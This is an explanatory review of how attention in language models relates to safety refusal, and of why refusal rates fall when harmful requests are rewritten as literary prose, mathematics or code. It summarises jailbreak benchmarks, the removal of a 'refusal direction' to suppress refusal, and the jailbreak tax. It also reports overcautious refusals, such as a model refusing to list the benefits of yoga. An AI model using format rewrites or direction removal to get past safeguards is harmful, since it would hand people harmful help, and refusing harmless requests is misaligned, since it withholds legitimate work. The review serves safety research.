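# Attention patterns and refusal in language models when a harmful request is written as plain text, mathematics or code

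## What are attention patterns, and what is refusal?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. At each point in the text, attention gives a numerical weight to that point and every earlier one, and the full set of these weights is the model's attention pattern. Refusal is when a model that has gone through safety training declines certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime, usually in a short stock phrase. Attention is the only component of a transformer that moves information from one place in the text to another, so a model can refuse a request because of its content only if attention carries information about that content to the place where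 the answer begins.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the usual notation, in which a prompt is a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and each token has its own fixed list of numbers, called its embedding vector. Small details of the writing affect how the text is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. In code, a run of spaces can become one token that marks how far a line is indented, and in LaTeX, the notation for typesetting mathematics, the backslash may be its own token. Two prompts that mean the same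 thing to a person can therefore become quite different token sequences.

The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

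$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The attention term takes in the vectors of tokens 1 to $i$, so a token can receive information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) takes in only the vector of token $i$, so it can transform the information already in that vector but cannot add information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

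Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes there stays until another layer cancels it. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel between layers. They worked mostly on tiny models without MLP layers, and they call this a major weakness because they had made much less progress in understanding MLP layers. Any account of refusal in terms of attention alone also leaves the role of MLP layers unexplained.

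### How a head computes its weights

Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately to the residual stream. For every token a head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, by multiplying the token's residual stream with two matrices that the model learned in training. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

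$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\,\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\,\big)}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the matching score, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

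Take a head with $d = 4$ (real heads often have 64 or 128) and the three tokens "Cats", "chase" and "mice". The head is updating "mice", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| chase | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| mice | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

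The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is the token's exponential divided by that total. Two thirds of this head's attention goes to "Cats". If the sentence had one more early token with a scaled score of 1, the total would rise to 13.83 and the weight on "Cats" would drop to 0.534, even though "Cats" and its match with "mice" were unchanged. The weights always sum to 1, so a longer text tends to make each one smaller.

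A full model has many of these lists. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models from Meta that recur throughout this literature, each have 32 layers of 32 heads, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On a prompt of 100 tokens, each head produces 5,050 weights, and the whole model produces more than five million. Researchers who report that "attention" moved from one part of a prompt to another have averaged over most of these weights or picked out a few.

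### Where a head looks and what it copies

The weights settle only half of what a head does. Two further matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, determine what the head takes from each token and writes into the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two separable circuits. Queries and keys form the QK circuit, which determines how much the head attends to each token. Values and output form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. For a given attention weight, a source token has the same effect on the head's output regardless of which token attends to it.

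This separation affects a model's predictions. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind" and "bay", as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Such a head copies the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

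A token with a high attention weight can still contribute very little to the output. In the example above, suppose that the vectors $W_O W_V x_j$ have lengths 0.1 for "Cats", 3 for "chase" and 1 for "mice". Multiplied by the attention weights, these lengths become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.25, so "Cats" contributes least to the output despite having by far the largest weight.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that, in practice, a token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to a head's output. The study ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, and recorded every head's weights and the lengths of the weighted vectors. Heads in BERT put very large weights on commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors from these tokens were short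 and generally contributed little to the output. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that the vector tended to be shorter when the weight was larger. Kobayashi and colleagues take this to support an earlier suggestion that a head puts weight on such a token when it has no useful information to take from the others, since the weights must sum to 1. BERT is not a chat model and it processes text in both directions, so the figures may not hold for chat models. But chat models also multiply each weight by a vector whose length can vary, so a large weight can have a small effect in them too.

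Attention patterns are also harder to interpret from the middle layers onward, because by then a token's residual stream holds much information that earlier heads brought in from other tokens. A head that attends mainly to a full stop may be collecting a summary of the preceding sentence, and a head that gives no weight to an alarming word may already have that word's meaning from another token.

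### How models come to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text from the web, will continue most requests in some way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two such models on 330 harmful instructions. A judge model rated 68.6% of the answers from Llama 2 7B and 85.4% of those from Google's Gemma 7B as harmful. For the safety-trained versions, the figures were 0% and 2.1%.

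Developers produce this change in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and a reward based on people's preferences makes the favoured ones more likely. Direct preference optimization uses similar comparisons between better and worse answers but trains the model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

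Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few phrases. On the same 330 instructions, the safety-trained Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues also compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions token by token and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens of the answer. When the researchers started the pretrained models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma, without any safety training. They attribute the importance of the first tokens to how models are trained. People do not write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then refuses, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal is seldom penalised for what would have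 come later. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, but whether they refuse is largely determined at the very start of the answer, so the natural place to look is the model's state just before its first word.

### The tokens between the request and the answer

Chat software wraps each message in a template of fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. The template tokens that matter for refusal come after the user's message, just before the model's answer. As Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, template tokens before the message can't hold any information about it, because attention only runs backwards. The tokens after the message can draw on the entire request. Since these tokens are identical in every conversation, any difference in their vectors between requests must have come through attention, so they hold, in effect, the model's summary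 of the prompt. Yin, Han and Li (2026) therefore take their measurements in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* at the end of the instruction, because the model integrates the context there before it answers.

Leong and colleagues tested how far refusal depends on these tokens in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length in tokens, so that length could not explain differences in attention. For each head, they added up the weights that the last position gave to the instruction and to the template tokens. On harmful prompts, a sizeable minority of heads shifted weight from the instruction to the template. The researchers then recorded internal values on harmless prompts and inserted them while the model processed harmful ones. Values from the template positions raised the probability that the model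 would comply much more than values from the instruction did. This second experiment is stronger evidence because it changes something inside the model, whereas the shift in weights could be a side effect.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models refused fewer plainly worded harmful instructions when the closing template tokens were removed. The share refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B. Some of that drop may have occurred because prompts without the tokens are unlike anything in the models' chat training. All three models still refused most of the requests, so the template tokens strengthen refusal but are not its only source. The paper also found that a model can register a request as harmful and yet not refuse it.

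### The refusal direction

If the vectors at the template tokens summarise the prompt, the ones that lead to refusal should differ in some regular way from the ones that do not. Arditi and colleagues looked for the simplest such difference. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the residual stream over each set at a given layer $l$ and template position $i$, and subtracted:

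$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean for harmful prompts and $\nu$ the mean for harmless ones. The result is an arrow that points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate, and the researchers kept the one that had the strongest effect on refusal, in both directions, while changing the model's other behaviour least.

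For example, suppose that in two dimensions the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless ones average (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so only the first coordinate matters. A new prompt with the vector (2.5, 4) has a component of 2.5 along this direction. Removing the direction (directional ablation) sets that component to zero and leaves (0, 4). Adding the direction to the original vector gives (4.5, 4).

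Arditi and colleagues tested both operations on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply lowered the refusal rate, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Together, the tests show that the direction clearly affects whether the models refuse. The tests matter because two sets of prompts can differ along a direction that has no effect on what a model does.

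But the method compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the direction may mix recognising harm with deciding to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead computes the same difference of means between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not, then measures how closely the vector of a new question aligns with the resulting direction.

There may be more than one such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation procedure to search for any direction with the right effects, instead of deriving one from averages. They found several that operate independently of one another. They also found cones, which are regions spanned by several directions, in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language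 Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them made the model refuse more, with nearly the same increase in wrongly refused harmless requests. The directions differed mostly in how they made the model refuse.

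A result from October 2026 partly reconciles these findings. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to switch refusal on and off reliably in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and adding more brought little or no improvement, though several different directions worked. Even five directions were not enough for refusal in general, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. The single direction is therefore still a reasonable tool for studying the refusal of harmful requests. However, it is only one of several that work, and a low reading along it does not prove that nothing else in the model is registering the request.

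Stock phrases may help explain why a single direction has so much influence over refusal. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that each training example pushes the model's final vector towards the first token of the desired answer. If every refusal starts with the same token, all the examples push in the same direction. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors effectively fills. For the first tokens of the training refusals, the stable rank equals $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is therefore 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 2 if half start with the most common one. In experiments on a model with one billion parameters, more varied openings went together with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then did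 less damage to refusal. The training updates only partly matched the refusal direction, and nobody has yet shown the same results in a large model.

### Prompt format

A prompt format is the form in which someone writes a request, such as plain text, verse, mathematics or code. A harmless question shows what changes. In plain text it might read: "A recipe for 4 people takes 300 grams of flour. How much flour do I need for 6 people?" As mathematics it becomes an equation to solve for $x$:

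$$\frac{x}{6} = \frac{300}{4}$$

And as code it becomes a function to evaluate:

```
def flour(people):
    return 300 / 4 * people

flour(6)
```

All three versions give the answer 450 grams, but their tokens differ. The equation doesn't contain the words "recipe", "people" or "flour", and a reader who saw it alone could not tell that it concerned cooking. The function keeps two of those words, but only as names that a programmer could change without affecting the result. It also adds brackets, indentation and a keyword that have no counterpart in the sentence. An attention head that reacts to the word "flour" could therefore react to it in the sentence and the function, but not in the equation. The refusal rate for harmful requests also varies with the format, by amounts that depend heavily on the model and the test.

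## How much do refusal rates differ between plain text, mathematics and code?

Models that refuse nearly every harmful request in plain words will often answer the same request in an unfamiliar style. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rewrote harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, in five literary or scholarly styles without changing their goal. The attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that drew an answer the judges labelled harmful, was 3.84% for the original wording and 55.75% for the benchmark overall. The paper gives 55.14% for the rewritten requests alone, which is odd because including the originals should lower the overall figure, but this discrepancy is tiny compared with the gap of more than 50 points between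 the original and rewritten requests.

Attack success on the rewritten requests varied widely between models, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size doesn't explain the spread, since GPT-5.4 Mini (22.5%) had a lower rate than the larger GPT-5.4 (30.2%). Performance on the original plain-text requests doesn't explain it either, because developers rank quite differently on the two sets. The results by developer imply that attack success on the original requests was roughly 3% for Anthropic's models, 2% for Moonshot's and under 1% for MiniMax's. On the rewritten requests, it was 17%, 74% and 29% respectively.

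Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusal depends too much on surface form, because models react more to familiar dangerous wording than to what the user is trying to get. This is a case of mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers fewer kinds of text than a model can understand. But the rewritten prompts also give the model a different task from the originals, so the benchmark measures the combined effect of wording and task. Attack success also varied with the style, from 36.83% to 64.68%. Since every rewrite is prose, the benchmark gives no direct evidence about equations or programs.

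### Mathematics

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested eight models on two benchmarks. Putting harmful requests in surface mathematical notation made attacks no more successful than plain wording, but fully restating the requests as mathematical problems raised the average attack success rate to between 46% and 56%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini were substantially more resistant than older models.

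This result counts against the simplest explanation, that unusual symbols distract the model, because surface notation would then have raised attack success too. An explanation based on attention therefore has to account for why full restatement in mathematics raises attack success when surface notation does not. Full restatement also changes several things at once, including the prompt's vocabulary, length and task, and the averages do not show which of these changes matters.

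Models also refuse harmless mathematics when its words are alarming. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewrote school arithmetic problems to be about topics such as bombs and drug trafficking, while keeping the numbers and answers the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the resulting problems, though the researchers inflated this rate by trying up to five topics per problem until the model refused. Together with the result for surface notation, this still suggests that refusal depends more on a request's vocabulary than on its mathematical form.

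### Code, images and newer models

For code, the most recent figures come from system cards, in which developers publish safety tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model that differ only in the safeguards around it. Its three relevant tests all ran without the extra safeguards. The first used single harmful requests in seven languages. In the second, the model worked as a coding agent and received 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, ten times each. The third consisted of 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer.

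| Model | Harmless answers to single requests | Refusal of malicious coding | Refusal of malicious computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.67% | 90.3% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 83.6% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 90.7% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 90.7% | 85.71% |

All four models score highest in the first column, but the columns differ in too many ways for this to show that the models are weaker on code. The first column counts harmless answers and the other two count refusals, the requests are different, and the coding agent had its own system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The last two columns also show no consistent order, since Opus 5 did worse on coding than on computer use, while the other three models did better. The gap of almost seven points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on coding amounts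 to about four of the 61 requests. Most importantly, the coding test uses requests *for* code, not requests written *as* code, and none of the three tests gives a model the same request in two formats.

A system prompt can change such figures considerably. On Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.53% of the single requests, up from 94.67%. Its failure rate fell by more than 90%, even though the users' requests were written the same way.

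A model's resistance to one kind of change may also be a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the literary rewrites, but Anthropic reported that it refused malicious coding requests much less reliably than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also refused more harmless requests, so part of its gain may be general caution.

OpenAI's newer models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, much better than earlier ones did. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that attacker models wrote this fixed set of prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes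 Astra's high refusal rates better evidence of general robustness. The set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, but results by subject don't show whether a particular format remains a weak point.

In the same system card, Astra generally gave safe answers to requests combining text and images more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It did so less often on hateful content, but that difference was not statistically significant. How a request is presented still makes some difference in the newest models. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate.

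### Refusals by the model and by its safeguards

In commercial products, a separate classifier may block a request regardless of what the model itself would have done. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the classifiers in Claude Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it considers the safeguards equally robust. Because these blocks come from the classifiers, the drop is not evidence that the model itself refuses less.

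Evaluators count these substitute answers differently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis blended the substitute answers into a single score. Either choice is defensible for choosing a product, but a classifier's block is no use for research on attention because it doesn't show how the main model processed the request.

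Safeguards can also make the whole system look far more robust than the model inside it. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker from the testing company Gray Swan obtained useful information from Fable 5.1 for only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. This figure is not directly comparable with the refusal rates in the table, because it comes from different requests and measures attacks on the whole system rather than refusals by the model.

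### Judging refusal and attack success

The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor clearly harmful. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 40, gives harmful answers to 35, and gives unclear answers to the other 25. Its refusal rate is 40% and its attack success rate is 35%. A stricter judge that labels the 25 unclear answers harmful would put the attack success rate at 60%, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

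Models often announce a refusal and then help, or do the reverse, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified answers by what they delivered. They collected 3,200 answers to harmful requests from 16 models and sorted them into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. A judge model labelled the answers, and it agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 test cases. That check did not compare formats, so a judge that is accurate on ordinary prose could still mislabel an answer that consists mostly of equations.

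Galisai and colleagues took the majority label from three judge models, and people decided the cases that remained uncertain. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested. The judges were given only the answer, so they could not check whether it served the goal of the request. They were also instructed to label uncertain cases unsafe, which probably raises measured attack success most on the rewritten requests, where clear refusals are rare. Even if the judges had marked every unclear answer as harmful, the gap would still mean that models clearly refused far fewer of the rewritten requests. It is less certain how many of the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

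Developers' own grading varies too. Anthropic grades strictly to catch a wider range of possible failures. Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, and the grading flagged many of these answers even when they discouraged the user. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed some slippage in the later model's harmlessness scores but suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong. OpenAI's main measure is safe completion, meaning that the answer and any actions stay within company policy, so a model can pass without refusing if it gives a limited, safe answer.

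### Whether both versions make the same request

Comparing refusal rates between formats assumes that each version makes the same harmful request. If a rewrite loses the harmful goal, the model has nothing to refuse. If the goal is still there but the model cannot work it out, the model doesn't refuse because it hasn't understood the request, and better safety training might not change that.

Nikolić and colleagues checked for this in their arithmetic experiment by rewording the alarming problems a second time, with unicorns and magic potions in place of bombs. They kept an alarming problem only if the model had solved its harmless counterpart. The check mattered because Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original school problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions. The rewording may have garbled some problems, or the strange settings may have confused the model. Safety training is an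 unlikely cause, since nothing in the unicorn problems was harmful.

A study of formats could use the same design by converting harmless questions in the same way as the harmful ones and checking whether the model still answers them correctly. This would also show whether the model refuses more requests of every kind in a given format. The humanities benchmark has only harmful tasks, so it cannot show whether a model refuses because it detects the harm or because the prose is unusual.

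Length and the requested output usually change along with the format. An equation may be much shorter than the sentence it replaces, and a full restatement much longer. Since attention weights sum to 1, a change in length alters the attention pattern even if the harmful content has the same effect on the model. The requested output could also affect refusal by itself, because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, and a program or proof opens differently from advice.

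### The jailbreak tax

An answer that gets past refusal may still be wrong. It is hard to check this on dangerous topics, because few people can say whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a developer is unlikely to release a version of its model without safety training for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics. They then applied eight existing jailbreak methods and counted correct answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

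$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before anyone makes it refuse them. JailUtil is the share of non-refused answers that are correct, so the tax does not depend on how often the jailbreak works. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, originally solved 93.9% of the school arithmetic problems. With one method the tax on these problems reached 91%, so only about 8% of the answers were correct. Counting only refusals would have classed all of those wrong answers as successes for the jailbreak.

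The largest tax in the study was 92%, while some methods reduced accuracy little or not at all. The tax was not clearly related to how often a method succeeded, so a high attack success rate does not show that the answers are good. Larger models did not have a lower tax either. The loss does not seem to come from the training or instructions that made the models refuse, because the models did as well as before on unrelated subjects, and directly undoing the restriction restored the lost accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals came from its own safety training. Two methods got it to answer more than 99% of the alarming arithmetic problems, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

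These models are now old, and arithmetic is only a stand-in for the knowledge that a harmful request seeks. None of the eight methods restated a request as formal mathematics or code, so the drop in answer quality for those formats could be larger or smaller. The methods that changed the question's wording most tended to reduce answer quality more, which is some reason to expect that a full restatement would also make answers worse.

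## How can attention be compared across prompts written in different forms?

A request written as a sentence and the same request written as a program usually have different numbers of tokens, so researchers cannot compare their attention patterns weight by weight. Instead they reduce each pattern to a few summary measures. The choice of measure matters because attention to the harmful words can fall by one measure and rise by another for the same pair of prompts. These measures only describe where the model attended, so researchers have to change something inside the model to find out whether attention affected refusal.

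### Attention share and attention rate

The simplest measure is the attention share, the sum of the weights that fall on a chosen set of tokens $S$. For head $h$ in layer $l$ it is

$$s^{(l,h)}(S) = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{nj}^{(l,h)}$$

where $n$ is the token whose attention the researcher reads. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, take $n$ to be the last token of the input, since the model produces the first token of its answer from there. Their $S$ is the harmful span, the tokens that state the harmful request. They divide the span's share in the altered prompt by its share in the original to get the attention rate:

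$$\mathrm{ar}^{(l,h)} = \frac{s^{(l,h)}_{\text{altered}}(S)}{s^{(l,h)}_{\text{original}}(S)}$$

A rate of 1 means that the share stayed the same, and a rate of 0.5 means that it halved.

A span's share of attention tends to shrink as the prompt gets longer, whatever the extra text is about. For example, an 8-token span might get a share of 0.40 in a 20-token prompt and 0.20 in an 80-token rewrite that keeps the span.

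| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 20 | 80 |
| Tokens in the span | 8 | 8 |
| Attention share of the span | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average weight per span token | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Share if attention were uniform | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share relative to uniform attention | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Although the attention rate is 0.5, attention to the span doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 relative to uniform attention, in which every token gets the same weight. In the original, the head gave span tokens the same average weight as the others. In the rewrite, each span token gets 0.025 on average, while the other 72 tokens share 0.80, or about 0.011 each. If the head had still weighted the two groups equally, the span's share would have dropped to 0.10. The attention rate would then have been 0.25, which is the neutral value in this example and half the observed rate.

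Both numbers are correct. A head's output is a weighted sum, so the span's vectors enter it with half their former weight. That matters if the model failed to refuse because the signal from the harmful words was too weak. If it failed because the head no longer picks out the harmful words, the comparison with uniform attention is the relevant one, and here it gives the opposite result.

Some studies average the weights in a group of tokens instead of adding them. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare poems with prose, because its poems were 3.3 times longer on average. An average corrects for the size of the group but not for the length of the rest of the prompt. In the table, the average weight per span token halves, as the share does. A better control would be to add neutral text to the original prompt until it is as long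 as the rewrite, then measure the span's share again.

### Attention entropy

Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weights, without reference to any particular tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{j \le n} \alpha_{nj} \ln \alpha_{nj}$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens get equal weight. The weights 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 from the earlier example of "Cats", "chase" and "mice" give an entropy of 0.83. Since $e^{0.83}$ is about 2.3, the head's attention is as spread out as an even split over about 2.3 tokens.

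The highest possible entropy also increases with length, from 3.00 for 20 tokens to 4.38 for 80. Researchers should therefore divide entropy by this maximum, $\ln n$ for $n$ tokens, before they compare formats. Entropy can be calculated without deciding which tokens are harmful, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether a head concentrates on a dangerous word or a comma.

### Attention sinks

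Many attention heads concentrate on tokens that carry almost no information, called attention sinks. The most common sink is the first token of the text, often a special marker for the beginning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker on a typical prompt.

Attention sinks depend little on content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention weight on average. By this standard, 99% of the heads in the pretrained Llama 3 8B had a sink on natural text, and 91% had one on random tokens. The figure for the chat version was almost the same. The kind of text made a negligible difference across 17 parts of the Pile, a collection of training text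 that includes code and mathematics. A change of format is therefore unlikely to remove the sink.

The first token attracts so much weight because its key points in a direction that matches the queries of nearly all other tokens. Its value vector is much shorter than average, however, so the head copies little from it. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker, which has the shortest value vector. When the previous token is not an apostrophe, the head therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream, much as BERT's heads do when they attend to the separator token. They argue that attending to the first token also keeps tokens from mixing too much information. When they changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change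 spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning marker.

A sink can distort a comparison even if its own weight changes only slightly. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token, which is the sink, and 0.10 to the harmful span in a short prompt, then 0.70 and 0.15 in a longer one. The attention rate is 1.5 (0.15/0.10), but in both prompts the span gets half of the weight that does not go to the sink. This could happen in practice, because Gu and colleagues found that their sink measure tends to fall as the text gets longer, and they fixed the length at 64 tokens for fair comparisons. The obvious correction is to leave out the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1.

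*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) also found sinks at later tokens, mostly in the middle layers. These are harder to correct for, because a later token can hold information from the text before it, so leaving it out may discard something useful. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists the difficulty of interpreting attention among the main problems that sinks cause.

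### Which token, which layers and which heads

Hu and colleagues measure attention from the last input token, before the model has written anything. Sorokoletova and colleagues measure it from the first 50 tokens of the answer, which also shows how attention changes as the model writes. But a refusal and a helpful answer contain different words, which have different attention patterns. If the model refuses the prose version of a request and answers the poem, part of the difference in attention may result from the refusal rather than cause it. Measuring from the last input token avoids this problem but misses harmful content that reached that token through other tokens.

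Attention also differs between layers. According to *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, the first two layers spread attention fairly evenly and the final layer attends mostly to nearby tokens. An average over all layers mixes these patterns. Sorokoletova and colleagues instead grouped the 40 layers of Qwen3 14B by how similar their attention was. This gave four groups, which contained, in order, the first layer, the next four, the next two and the last 33. The grouping was the same for poems and prose, so it can be used to compare them. However, an effect confined to two or three late layers could disappear in the group of 33.

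Researchers also have to combine the weights from the heads within a layer. Suppose four heads give a harmful word weights of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50 in one format, and 0.14 each in another. The average is 0.14 in both formats, but the maximum falls from 0.50 to 0.14. Sorokoletova and colleagues use the maximum, which preserves the signal of a single specialised head. But the maximum may come from a different head for every token, and the resulting numbers no longer sum to 1, so they are not strictly shares of attention.

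An average attention rate can be above 1 even when the heads' combined share of attention falls. If one head's share for the span falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.004, their attention rates are 0.5 and 4.0, which average 2.25, although their combined share has dropped by about half. Because very small shares can produce very large ratios, a study that reports an average attention rate should also report the shares themselves.

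### Contribution

To take account of what a head copies as well as where it looks, Kobayashi and colleagues multiply the weight by the transformed value and take the length of the result. This is a token's contribution:

$$c_{nj} = \big\lVert \alpha_{nj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \big\rVert$$

This matters for comparisons between formats because the length of the transformed vector depends on the word. In BERT, rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). A rewrite that replaces rare words with common symbols could therefore reduce what heads copy, even if the attention weights stay the same.

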